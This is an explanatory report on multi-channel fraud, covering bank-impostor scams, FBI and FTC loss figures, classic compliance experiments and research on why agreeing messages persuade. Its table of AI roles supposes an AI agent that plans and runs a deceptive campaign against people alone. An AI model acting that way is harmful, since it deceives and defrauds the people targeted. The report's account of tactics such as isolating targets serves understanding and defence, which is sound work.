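# AI-run manipulation across several channels: the psychology of compliance, tests of AI models, and safeguards

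## What multi-channel manipulation is

Multi-channel manipulation is an attempt to influence one person by deception or pressure through several channels, such as a text message, a phone call and a website, so that each seems to confirm the others. Fraudsters have used it to get money, passwords or access to accounts since long before they had help from artificial intelligence. AI systems can now write the messages, imitate a voice and keep up a conversation, which raises the question of how much of such a fraud a model could run by itself.

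In an invented example of multi-channel manipulation, a customer gets a text that appears to come from their bank about a suspicious payment. Two minutes later, someone calls, claims to work in the bank's fraud team, mentions the text and reads out a case number. The caller then directs the customer to an official-looking web page that shows the same payment and case number, so the text, the call and the page all agree.

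All three come from one sender, who invented the payment and the case number, put the number on the page and read it out over the phone. The bank is not involved. The matching number shows only that whoever built the page is working with whoever is calling, and it would match even if both the page and the call were fake.

The FBI's 2022 alert *Cybercriminals Trick Victims into Transferring Funds to "Reverse" Instant Payments* describes a close real counterpart. A text asked whether the customer had made a large payment. Once the customer replied, someone called from a number that appeared to match the bank's support line and offered to reverse the payment. The callers had often researched the customer and could recite their past addresses, social security number or the last digits of an account. They led the customer through steps on the bank's genuine website or app, and the "reversal" sent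 the money to the criminals. In many cases the contact went on for days.

Later versions add more apparent sources. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes cases in which a scammer posing as a bank employee tells the customer that a thief has bought firearms in their name, and brings in a second impostor who plays a police officer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, noted in *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) that many scammers now impersonate more than one organisation in a single scam.

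### The terms

A channel is a route by which a message reaches a person, such as email, text message, phone call, video call or website. A cue is a detail the person uses to judge whether a request is genuine, such as a voice, a logo or a caller's number. The number of cues can vary separately from the number of channels, since a single phone call can carry half a dozen cues and a second channel may add only one. A researcher who adds a phone call to an email in an experiment usually adds several cues as well, and cannot easily tell which of them made the difference.

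Corroboration is the support one cue gives another because the two seem to come from separate sources. The invented fraud depends on its cues seeming separate. Why agreeing cues persuade people is a question for psychology, but the relevant research is new. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review article on fraud research, describes the work on how scammers lure their victims as "just emerging".

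A campaign is a planned series of contacts with one or more targets, from the first approach to the final request. Some campaigns, like the bank fraud above, can be over in an hour, but cryptocurrency investment fraud runs much longer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a first contact by text, social media, advertisement or dating app, after which the conversation soon moves to a messaging platform. There the scammers often introduce the target to an investment group of supposed insiders, and then to a fake trading platform that displays fake profits. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand made-up taxes and fees. Some victims later receive fraudulent offers to recover their losses.

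Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. The FBI's 2025 alert limits the term to texts, calls and emails, and treats counterfeit websites as a separate method. The broader sense is more useful here because a counterfeit login page also deceives the person who types into it. Phishing is social engineering by fraudulent message, usually email, and vishing is social engineering by phone.

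Compliance is doing what one is asked, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. A customer who half doubts a caller's story but moves the money anyway, to be safe, has complied. Someone can also believe the whole story and not act on it. Fraud losses come from compliance, while many studies of persuasion measure beliefs, so a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

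Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. A good argument persuades without manipulating, while the bank impostor does both. Cases between these two are harder to classify.

Suppose a bank's real fraud team rings a customer and truthfully says that a thief is emptying their account. The customer is frightened and acts within a minute. This is fair persuasion, because the caller has said nothing false and the fear fits the danger, so it helps the customer see how urgent the matter is. If the caller also tells the customer not to hang up, ring back or speak to anyone else, the caller is using the fear to prevent the checking that a calmer person would do. This is manipulation, even though every factual statement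 is true. Stopping a theft may excuse some pressure, but "manipulation" describes how the influence works, and whether it is excusable is a separate question.

So true statements can still be used to manipulate. The fraudulent callers the FBI described in 2022 often recited correct addresses and account digits to support a false identity.

The second case is a charity appeal by a chatbot posing as a human volunteer. The charity is real, its claims are accurate and it receives the money. The appeal is deceptive, but the definition covers only influence that *works* by deceiving, and it is not obvious that this appeal does. A donor who cared only about the charity's record would have given the same amount to a labelled chatbot. But the chatbot manipulated any donor who gave because they thought a person had spent an hour of their evening writing to them. The case against it is stronger if it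 invents a childhood memory of hunger or denies being a machine when the donor asks.

Nobody can tell from a single donation which kind of donor made it. But an experiment could tell a random half of many donors that they are talking to a machine, then compare what the two halves give. The difference would be a fair estimate of how much the concealment affected donations. Without such a comparison, a finding that a chatbot raised donations would be evidence of persuasion, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot manipulated donors.

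### Three roles for AI

"AI-run fraud" can mean three quite different arrangements, and they differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Role of the AI | What the model does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Drafts an email, a profile or a script, or produces a cloned voice | Choose the targets, send the messages, deal with whoever answers |
| Assistant | Handles the conversations with targets | Set the goal, pick the targets, step in when needed, collect the money |
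| Agent | Plans the campaign, chooses the channels and their order, adapts to replies, makes the final request | Supply a goal, at most |

The FBI's annual report has examples of the first role and something close to the second. Chat generators write emails in the style of a chief executive, scammers build dating profiles and scripts with AI, and investment fraudsters use it to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. In each example a criminal uses AI for part of the job, and the report's account of AI-related fraud does not include a model that ran a campaign alone.

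Different kinds of evidence apply to different rows of the table. Laboratory experiments on compliance, recordings of fraud pitches and victims' accounts mostly don't involve AI, but they are evidence about what works on people, whoever the sender is. Field tests in which employees receive phishing emails written by a model concern the tool. Experiments in which a model talks a person into a belief or a donation concern the assistant, since researchers choose the goal and recruit the audience. Reports on scam networks can concern any of the three, depending on who decided what. Only tests in which the model must plan and run the whole sequence concern the agent, and these probably use simulated targets (computer models that play the victim).

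It is easy to confuse one row with the next. A model that writes excellent emails helps a human offender work faster or at lower cost, which researchers call uplift. This is only weak evidence that the model could act as the agent, because an agent would also have to keep its story consistent across a text, a call and a web page for days, and notice when a target has started to doubt it.

### The scale of fraud, and what the counts miss

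The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Fraud that used the internet or other technology made up 45% of the complaints and about 85% of the losses. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $3.0 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate business communications to redirect payments.

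According to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion. This total should not be added to IC3's, because the FTC's database includes IC3 complaints. About $3.5 billion of the FTC's figure went to impostors. In a pattern almost identical to the invented case, some of the costliest of these scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their money to protect it (FTC, June 2026).

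The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893,346,472 in losses, roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, business email compromise for $30 million, and romance and confidence fraud for $19 million.

These figures are easy to misread because the FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. The label includes complaints about fake "AI-powered" trading schemes, even if no model wrote any of the pitch. Such schemes do exist, and the FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about how much AI could boost people's earnings. The label also excludes victims who never suspected that a machine wrote the messages. The FBI believes there are many of these victims, and points out that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, while losses with a reported AI link were $632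 million. That is plausible, but the gap is poor evidence for it because much of the investment fraud may have involved no AI.

The FBI data also have smaller problems. The breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints. The tables for complainants over 60 have no AI figures for 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show a trend for that group. The label shows only that AI was mentioned, not what it did, so the $893 million cannot be divided among cases where AI was a tool, an assistant or an agent.

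Even the totals for ordinary fraud are unreliable. Seto Bagdoyan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained why in the testimony *Consumer Protection* (2026). US agencies share no definition of a scam and produce no joint estimate. The Federal Reserve has proposed a definition, "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain", but other agencies have not generally adopted it. IC3's complaint form has no box to tick for a scam, so analysts work out the type of crime from what people write in an open text field.

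Most victims also never complain. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that takes complaints about companies. Estimates of total losses scaled up from rates like these are very uncertain. The FTC estimates that consumers of all ages lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the agency's latest figures for people aged 60 and over, who reported losing about $3 billion but are estimated to have lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is wide largely because a few people with very large losses account for most of the money, and it is unclear how often such people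 stay silent.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, applies the same method to AI-enabled fraud and estimates losses of $6.3 billion. Both this figure and the $148 billion total are about seven times the FBI's own, so the AI estimate has every fault of the "AI related" label and also depends on a guess about unreported cases.

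These figures have no category for fraud across several channels. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. The FTC records how scammers reach people, but it sorts cases by how the person first learned of the fraud. In 2025, text messages were the most frequently reported method, while social media accounted for the largest losses, over $2 billion. The FTC would file the invented customer's loss under text messages, and that category would not show the phone call or the web page.

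## Laboratory experiments on why people comply

Fraud statistics record what people lost, but not why they did what the fraudster asked. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied why people comply more generally by putting volunteers under pressure and counting how many give way. The best-known list of these pressures comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, agreement by others (which he calls "social proof"), scarcity, commitment, reciprocity and liking. He later added a seventh, unity (the influence of a shared identity), which few independent researchers have tested.

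Experiments on authority and agreement found large effects, which later researchers have mostly replicated. For the other principles on the list, the effects are smaller, or the experiments measured something other than compliance.

### Authority

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each participant played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the standard version the learner cried out from the next room, and 25 of 40 participants (62.5%) still continued to 450 volts.

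Milgram ran 23 versions. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) did so. That average depends on which versions Milgram ran, so the differences between versions are more informative. The rate ranged from 1 in 40 in one version to 37 in 40 in another.

Explicit orders mattered most. When the experimenter let participants choose the voltage, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum. Distance also mattered. When the experimenter left the room and gave participants a phone number where they could reach him, 9 of 40 continued to the end. Fraudsters usually work at a distance, so 62.5% probably overestimates how many people would obey one over the phone.

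Signs of authority mattered less than textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, obedience did not reliably change. In another version, a supposed fellow participant took charge of the shocks, and 11 of 20 people obeyed him. This is weak evidence against the idea that impostors succeed mainly through the prestige of a bank or the police, since the sample was small and a real experimenter had put the supposed participant in charge.

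Small samples are a problem throughout. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed the first time and 20 of 40 the second. Haslam and colleagues also note that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed, and that some participants seem to have doubted the set-up. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present this research, cites historical work suggesting that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience. If so, his results show how much obedience a well-designed situation can produce, but are a poor guide to how much an ordinary order produces. The well-designed situation may be the more relevant one here, because fraudsters also adjust their methods until they work.

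Ethical rules now prevent American researchers from repeating the full experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, found a partial substitute. Of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, where the learner first protests, 79% continued to the end. Burger therefore stopped his own 70 participants at that point, and found obedience only slightly lower than Milgram had. How many would have gone on to 450 volts is an inference. Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found even higher obedience than Milgram in 2015, though with weaker shocks, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*

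Authority may not be the whole explanation either. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a 2025 study using Milgram's method, lists several competing explanations, including people's tendency to continue what they have started. Milgram's participants were told to give a stranger gradually stronger shocks, up to 450 volts, so each decision was only slightly worse than the last.

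### Agreement by others

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, told groups of seven to nine male students that they were taking an eyesight test. They looked at a line and said aloud which of three others had the same length. People answering without group pressure were wrong less than 1% of the time. But all but one student in each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time in those rounds.

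About a quarter of the participants never gave in. Of those who gave in, some decided the group must be right. Many others suspected the group was following its first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

Participants made errors 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did. Larger unanimous groups, of up to 15 people, raised the error rate little further.

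*Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) pooled 125 experiments that used Asch's task. On average, group pressure raised the number of errors by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect for social psychology, but the median experiment dates from 1966, so the figure mostly describes people of two generations ago. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), an earlier review of 133 experiments in 17 countries, found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It also lists failures to reproduce the effect, including one with British students around 1980 and one with Canadian students in 1990.

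The best recent test of Asch's conformity experiment reproduced its effect. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people on a Swiss campus, placing each among five confederates (people secretly working for the researchers). Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% in a second group that earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

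Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, with the confederates all answering yes in some groups and all no in others. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. They treat this gap as close to the result for lines, but it compares groups that the confederates pushed in opposite directions, so the shift from what people would have said alone may be only about half as large.

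Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval had no clear relationship to how often people conformed. Only openness to new experience was related to conformity, and Franzen and Mader want that result replicated before they rely on it. A single study of students cannot establish who is vulnerable, but this one does not support the common belief that only foolish or insecure people give in.

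### Small first steps and other sequences of requests

Some tactics depend on the order in which requests are made. Psychologists have studied three of these in particular, and the table gives the classic experiment for each. The first is by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966), and the other two are by Cialdini and colleagues (1975 and 1978).

| Tactic | Order of requests | Classic experiment | Compliance with and without the tactic |
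| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foot-in-the-door | A small request, then a larger one | Housewives answered a few questions about soap, and days later a caller asked to send a team to go through their cupboards | 53% and 22% |
| Door-in-the-face | A huge request that the person refuses, then a smaller one | Students refused to volunteer every week for two years, then heard a request to take young offenders to the zoo once | 50% and 17% |
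| Low-ball | An attractive request, then worse terms once the person has agreed | Students agreed to take part in an experiment, then learned that it began at 7 a.m. | 56% and 31% |

Later studies found smaller effects. Meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door put the average correlation between using the tactic and getting compliance at about 0.15 to 0.17. If half of all the people in an experiment comply, a correlation of 0.16 means that 58% comply with the tactic and 42% without it. In one of these reviews, nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications of the 1966 experiment in Poland and Ukraine. The tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

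Door-in-the-face has a better replication, though FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists only one. Oliver Genschow, who led it, describes it in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. His team put Cialdini's original requests to 410 people on a campus in Cologne. After refusing the huge request, 51% agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 34% without the huge request. Genschow calls this almost exactly the original pattern. The 51% is close to the original figure, but the 17-point gap is much smaller than the one in Arizona because more people in Cologne agreed without the huge request.

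The larger problem is that people don't always do what they agree to. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that door-in-the-face gets more people to agree to a request but has no statistically reliable effect on whether they then carry it out. A fraudster needs the victim to send the money, so the evidence that the tactic would help with fraud is weak.

Low-balling did change what people did in the original experiment, where nearly all the students who had agreed turned up at 7 a.m. Burger and David Caputo pooled the later studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.16, with the odds of compliance 2.47 times as high as for an honest request. The tactic works best when people commit themselves publicly, the terms change only modestly and the same person makes both requests. The invented taxes on withdrawals from fake trading platforms resemble a low-ball because the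 victim agrees to the investment before the price goes up, but the change in terms is far from modest. In frauds where a supposed bank employee passes the target on to a supposed police officer, a different person makes the later request. The low-ball experiments are therefore only loose evidence about either kind of fraud.

### Favours, liking and scarcity

Reciprocity is the felt duty to return a favour. In an experiment by Dennis Regan (1971), a confederate came back from a break with a soft drink for the participant, and later asked the participant to buy raffle tickets. People who had received a drink bought about twice as many. This held even when the confederate had earlier behaved unpleasantly, so the favour worked even if participants did not much like the confederate. Reciprocity may also explain door-in-the-face, since a person who sees the requester back down may feel obliged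 to give way too. Genschow reports that his data fit this explanation. The duty seems to fade with time, since Burger and colleagues (1997) found that a favour had much less effect after a week.

There is little direct evidence that people comply more with someone they like. Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that flattery and similar behaviour make people like the flatterer more but do not reliably bring the flatterer any reward. Most of this research concerns workplaces, where the target often has good reason to suspect a motive.

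In the classic study of scarcity, Stephen Worchel and colleagues (1975) offered people a cookie from a jar holding either two or ten. People rated the cookies from the jar of two as more desirable. A 2022 meta-analysis by Barton and colleagues, covering 416 effect sizes, found that scarcity modestly increases people's intention to buy. Nearly all of this research is about shopping, and people who intend to buy something don't always buy it.

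Urgency in fraud also differs from the scarcity tested in these experiments. A limited offer makes a product look more valuable, while a call about a thief emptying an account threatens a loss and leaves no time to check the claim. The experiments provide little evidence about this second kind of pressure, which is central to the bank frauds described earlier.

### What one dissenter changes

The most useful result in this literature for defence is that people conform less when somebody else disagrees with the group. When Asch gave some participants a partner who answered truthfully while the rest of the group kept giving wrong answers, those participants' errors fell to a quarter of the usual rate.

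In another version, the partner picked a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and participants' errors still fell to 9%. Hearing someone else break with the group, even with a wrong answer, seems to have made it easier for participants to say what they saw. When Bond pooled the later experiments, he left out every study with a divided majority, because a dissenter can more or less eliminate conformity.

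Milgram found something similar with orders. When participants worked alongside two supposed fellow teachers who both refused to continue, only 4 of 40 (10%) went to 450 volts. Popular accounts usually compare this with 65%, but that figure comes from a version in which the learner mentioned heart trouble. The rate in the matching version was 62.5%, so the conclusion is almost the same. Disagreement between authorities also had a large effect. When one experimenter said to stop and another said to continue, 4 of 20 participants went on to the end.

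Peers who urged participants to obey had a much weaker effect, raising obedience from 25 of 40 to 29 of 40. Haslam and colleagues found that this effect was only marginally significant, even after allowing for other differences between the versions. In both sets of experiments, one or two people who dissented changed behaviour more than several extra people who agreed.

This suggests why a fraudster would tell a target not to hang up or speak to anyone. On the phone with an impostor, the target hears only from people who accept the story. A spouse who says "that sounds odd" would provide dissent, even without knowing how the fraud works. If the laboratory results carry over to real fraud, the fraudster gains more by keeping that spouse out of the conversation than by adding a fourth accomplice.

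Burger included a condition in which participants watched one confederate refuse to go on, and they obeyed about as often as participants who had seen nobody refuse. One refusal may be too weak against a direct order, or it may take effect only after the point where Burger stopped the experiment. The evidence that a single dissenter helps people resist is strong for judgements and mixed for orders, and a call from a fake fraud team involves both.

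Asch also tested what happens when a participant loses a partner's support. In one version, the partner answered truthfully for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. The partner then joined the majority, and errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. In another version, the partner left the room for an appointment announced in advance, and errors rose less. By analogy, a relative who raises doubts and then has to leave may still do some good, but one whom the fraudster wins over may do none.

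The analogy is imperfect because Asch's partner sat in the same room, saw the same lines and spoke before the participant had to answer. A friend usually hears about a fraud from the target, who already half believes the story, and perhaps after the money has gone.

### Small effects and large numbers

These effects arguably don't amount to control over people. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in who complies. Flattery rarely works, and the foot-in-the-door technique sometimes has no effect. Asch's participants gave the right answer 63% of the time when everyone around them gave a wrong one, and over half of Milgram's participants refused at some point. On this evidence, a stranger who uses one of these tactics on a randomly chosen person will probably fail.

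Fraudsters can tolerate that, because they can approach so many people that a small effect on each one can still cause a lot of harm. Suppose 100,000 people receive a fraudulent request and 1% comply. If a tactic multiplies the odds of compliance by 2.47, as low-balling does in the pooled experiments, about 2.4% comply instead, which adds some 1,400 victims. This calculation borrows a ratio from experiments in which a much larger share of people complied, and the ratio may not hold for fraud.

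Whether a small average effect on compliance matters depends on the fraud. It is of little use in a campaign against one company's finance director, which has to work on that person. But it can add up across a mass text campaign, which needs only a few people to respond. Making each contact cheaper also helps a mass campaign, even if the messages become no more persuasive.

The experiments also mostly test one tactic at a time, while the bank impostor uses authority, urgency and a second voice in the same call. Several small effects might add up, or each might add less than the one before. Too much pressure could also make the target suspicious. Experiments on single tactics cannot show which of these happens, and counts of tactics in recorded fraud pitches show only which ones fraudsters combine.

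### Large sums, long relationships and real fear

Participants in these studies had very little of their own to lose. Franzen and Mader paid one franc per correct answer and say that larger rewards might reduce conformity further, or even end it. But higher stakes do not always make people more independent. Robert Baron and colleagues (1996) offered $20 to the most accurate participants in an eyewitness task. The reward cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard, presumably because participants wanted to be right and did not trust their own judgement. Deciding whether a caller really works for the bank is a hard task for most people. The experiment had only 90 participants, so it is little more than a reason not to assume that people become careful when their savings are at stake.

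Another gap is that most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, and even the foot-in-the-door studies allowed only a few days between requests. The participants were usually strangers to the people putting pressure on them. None of the experiments resembles romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds a relationship over weeks before suggesting a fake investment. Burger found that favours lose their force within a week, but his participants received only one favour, so the finding may not apply to someone who gets affectionate messages every day.

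Fear is the hardest of the three to study. No ethics committee would let a researcher convince people that a thief was emptying their bank account, and Burger stopped at 150 volts to spare his participants distress. Milgram's experiment frightened its participants, but the danger they saw was to someone else, and they could end it by refusing. The bank impostor's target believes that refusing will cost them their savings.

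## Why messages that confirm one another are believed

A frightened bank customer still has to decide whether the caller really works for the bank, based on a text, a voice and a web page that all agree. Agreement between sources is often good evidence, which is why detectives want a second witness. But its strength depends on how the sources came to agree, which the customer usually cannot see.

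### Three cues and one sender

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one genuine request for every nine fraudulent ones, a probability of 10%. To take account of a cue, the customer multiplies the odds by the cue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the cue is if the request is genuine than if it is fraudulent:

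odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds that a request is genuine start at 1 to 9, and that the text, the caller's manner and the web page are each three times as likely with a genuine request as with a fraudulent one. Suppose also that the cues are independent, so that frauds with a convincing text are no more likely than other frauds to have a convincing web page, and the same is true of genuine requests. Then the customer can multiply the odds by three for each cue, which raises them to 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

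If one sender produced all three cues, and anyone who can produce the first can produce the others, the call and the page are as likely to follow a fraudster's text as a bank's. Their likelihood ratios are 1, so only the text counts as evidence, and the right answer is 25%.

| How the later cues relate to the first | Calculation | Probability that the request is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3 | 75% |
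| Partly dependent (ratio of 1.5 each) | 1/9 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 43% |
| They add nothing | 1/9 × 3 = 0.33 | 25% |

A coordinated campaign exploits the difference between the first row and the last. Many real cases probably belong in the middle row, because faking a phone call takes more skill than faking a text.

The matching case number has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a single fraudster would produce a match about as reliably as a genuine bank. It seems like stronger evidence than it is because coincidence would almost never produce a match.

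A customer who arrives at 75% may have reasoned correctly, since 75% would be right if the text, the call and the page came from separate sources. The fraud can work because the target doesn't suspect a common sender, or because the target knows there might be one but still counts the cues separately. Most of the relevant experiments test only the second case, because the researchers tell participants how the sources are connected, which fraudsters don't do. The results are therefore most informative about a target who has already heard that all three contacts might come from the same person.

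### Experiments on double-counting

Economists call this second error correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by paying 140 people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers produced estimates of equal quality. A control group saw all four estimates. The other participants saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

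In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants with the overlapping reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew that each of the last three reports averaged computer A's 12 with another computer's estimate, so they could work out that the 10.5 came from an estimate of 9. Anyone who averaged the four reports would get 9.88, because computer A's 12 would count too heavily. The median answer in this group was 9.2, compared with 7.95 in the control group. The two groups differed in the expected direction in all ten rounds, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

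In the published version, Enke and Zimmermann scored each person, with 0 meaning they fully corrected for the overlap and 1 meaning they ignored it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people with overlapping reports and 0.05 among 47 with separate ones. Tripling the payment left the error almost unchanged, at 0.65, and participants did not improve over the ten rounds, though they received no feedback. When the researchers divided the participants statistically into two groups, about 17% were in the group that made almost no error.

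In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero, so Enke and Zimmermann (2019) treat complexity as a main cause of the error. It is unclear whether a bank customer would be more or less likely to make it. The participants had to do algebra, while the customer only has to think "these could all be the same person". But the participants also had five minutes per round, a diagram and nobody hurrying them.

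Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, used news articles instead of numbers. Each of five experiments split 240 Americans into three equal groups. In the first experiment, two groups read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. The third group read only one article on each side. Compared with the third group's, confidence in the optimistic prediction was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale when the articles cited four experts, and 13 points higher when they cited one expert four times.

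This need not be a mistake. If four journalists all chose the same expert, perhaps she is the best one to ask. In the second experiment, the texts all contained the same facts and had supposedly been written by students with no expertise. The increases were still similar, at 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a shared one. In the third, participants had to identify the sources before giving their opinion. The increases were 14 points for separate sources and 11 for a shared one, although in an analysis that left out the most extreme answers, people had partly discounted the repeated source.

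The fourth experiment first asked participants whether they would find articles more believable with separate sources or a shared one. Half chose separate sources. Even among these people, the shared source raised confidence by 14 points and separate sources by 20, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups compared had only about 40 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency to discount the shared source.

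The fifth experiment, which switched to articles reporting that students had or had not seen a bear on a school campus, had a very different result. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness quoted four times raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that four reports of one person's sighting are not four separate sightings.

The bank customer's question is arguably more like the question about the bear than the one about the Japanese economy, because whether someone is emptying an account is a plain fact that anyone with access to the account could see. If so, a customer who knew that one person was behind the text, the call and the page might discount them heavily, and the fraud would depend mostly on hiding the common sender. However, the single experiment about the bear is limited evidence for this conclusion.

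Researchers at the University of New South Wales later replicated the basic result, according to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Alister and colleagues showed each of 78 American adults mock social media posts about 60 real-world claims. Nearly everyone moved towards the consensus, and most paid no attention to whether the people who agreed had used the same sources. Only 23% consistently gave more weight to agreement based on independent sources.

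The number of repetitions also matters. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then three batches of three posts supporting one side. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited different experts or one expert repeatedly. After that, it kept rising for different experts and levelled off for the single one. The pattern appeared in two experiments, with 132 and 146 participants, but both concerned the same topic. A fraud with three or four contacts would fall in the range where repeating one expert raised confidence about as much as citing several.

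Older research suggests that people can be more discerning. In 1981 the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave all three. They called this the multiple-source effect and explained that listeners make a fresh effort to think about what each new speaker says. Consistent with this, extra speakers made weak arguments less persuasive. In a 1987 follow-up, multiple speakers lost their advantage when students heard that the speakers had worked together as a committee.

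These results probably differ because people discount agreement when the connection between sources is obvious and clearly matters, as with a committee or a lone eyewitness. They discount it much less when the connection is a citation or an averaging rule. Fraudsters hide the connection better than any of these experiments did. But the experiments all measured beliefs or estimates, and none asked participants to hand over money.

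### Trust by default, haste and familiarity

Correlation neglect is an error in weighing evidence, but a target may believe the messages without weighing evidence at all. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is false. They start to question it when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistent story or a warning from someone else. This habit serves people well because most of what they hear is honest.

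If Levine is right, a second channel adds little for a target who already believes the first. A consistent phone call should have its largest effect on people who have begun to doubt the text message and are looking for reassurance. Correlation neglect, by contrast, predicts that the call will strengthen belief in anyone who is not yet certain, including people who never felt suspicious.

Another explanation is that the target is rushed. Psychologists have long held that people examine a message's arguments when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or how many people agree. A customer who fears losing their savings is motivated to examine the arguments, but can't do so while the caller keeps talking. On this account, extra cues should help the fraudster most when the target has no time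 to think, and a pause should weaken their effect. The Bonn results fit this fairly well, since more money did not reduce the error but a simpler task did.

Haste and the multiple-source effect lead to opposite predictions about whether adding a source makes a weak story more convincing. A hurried target may simply count sources, so a third helps even if the story makes little sense. A target with time to think will examine what each new source says, and the third may draw attention to the story's flaws. An experiment could test both predictions by varying the time pressure, the number of sources and the quality of the story.

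Beliefs that people form quickly also tend to fade sooner. This doesn't matter in a bank fraud that ends within the hour, but romance-baiting lasts much longer. The theory predicts that romance-baiting needs either constant contact or something that still convinces the victim on reflection, such as an account balance that appears to grow.

People also rate statements they have seen before as more likely to be true than new ones. Roggeveen and Johar tested two explanations for this, that repeated statements feel familiar and that people assume they have heard the statements from several sources. Earlier research had strongly supported the familiarity explanation.

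If familiarity makes a fraudster's story believable, one caller who mentions the suspicious payment six times should be about as convincing as a text, a call and a web page that mention it twice each. If people are persuaded by agreement among several sources, the single caller should be less convincing.

There are limits to how much repetition increases belief. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a study in which people saw trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks. Belief rose with repetition, but most of the increase came within the first five to ten exposures. They also cite research suggesting that excessive repetition can cause distrust because it starts to look like an attempt to persuade.

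Finally, trust may carry over from one channel to another. In the payment-reversal fraud the FBI described in 2022, callers guided customers through the bank's real website or app. Customers who trusted the app may have extended some of that trust to the caller, who seemed to know how to use it, even though nothing in the app confirmed the caller's story about a thief.

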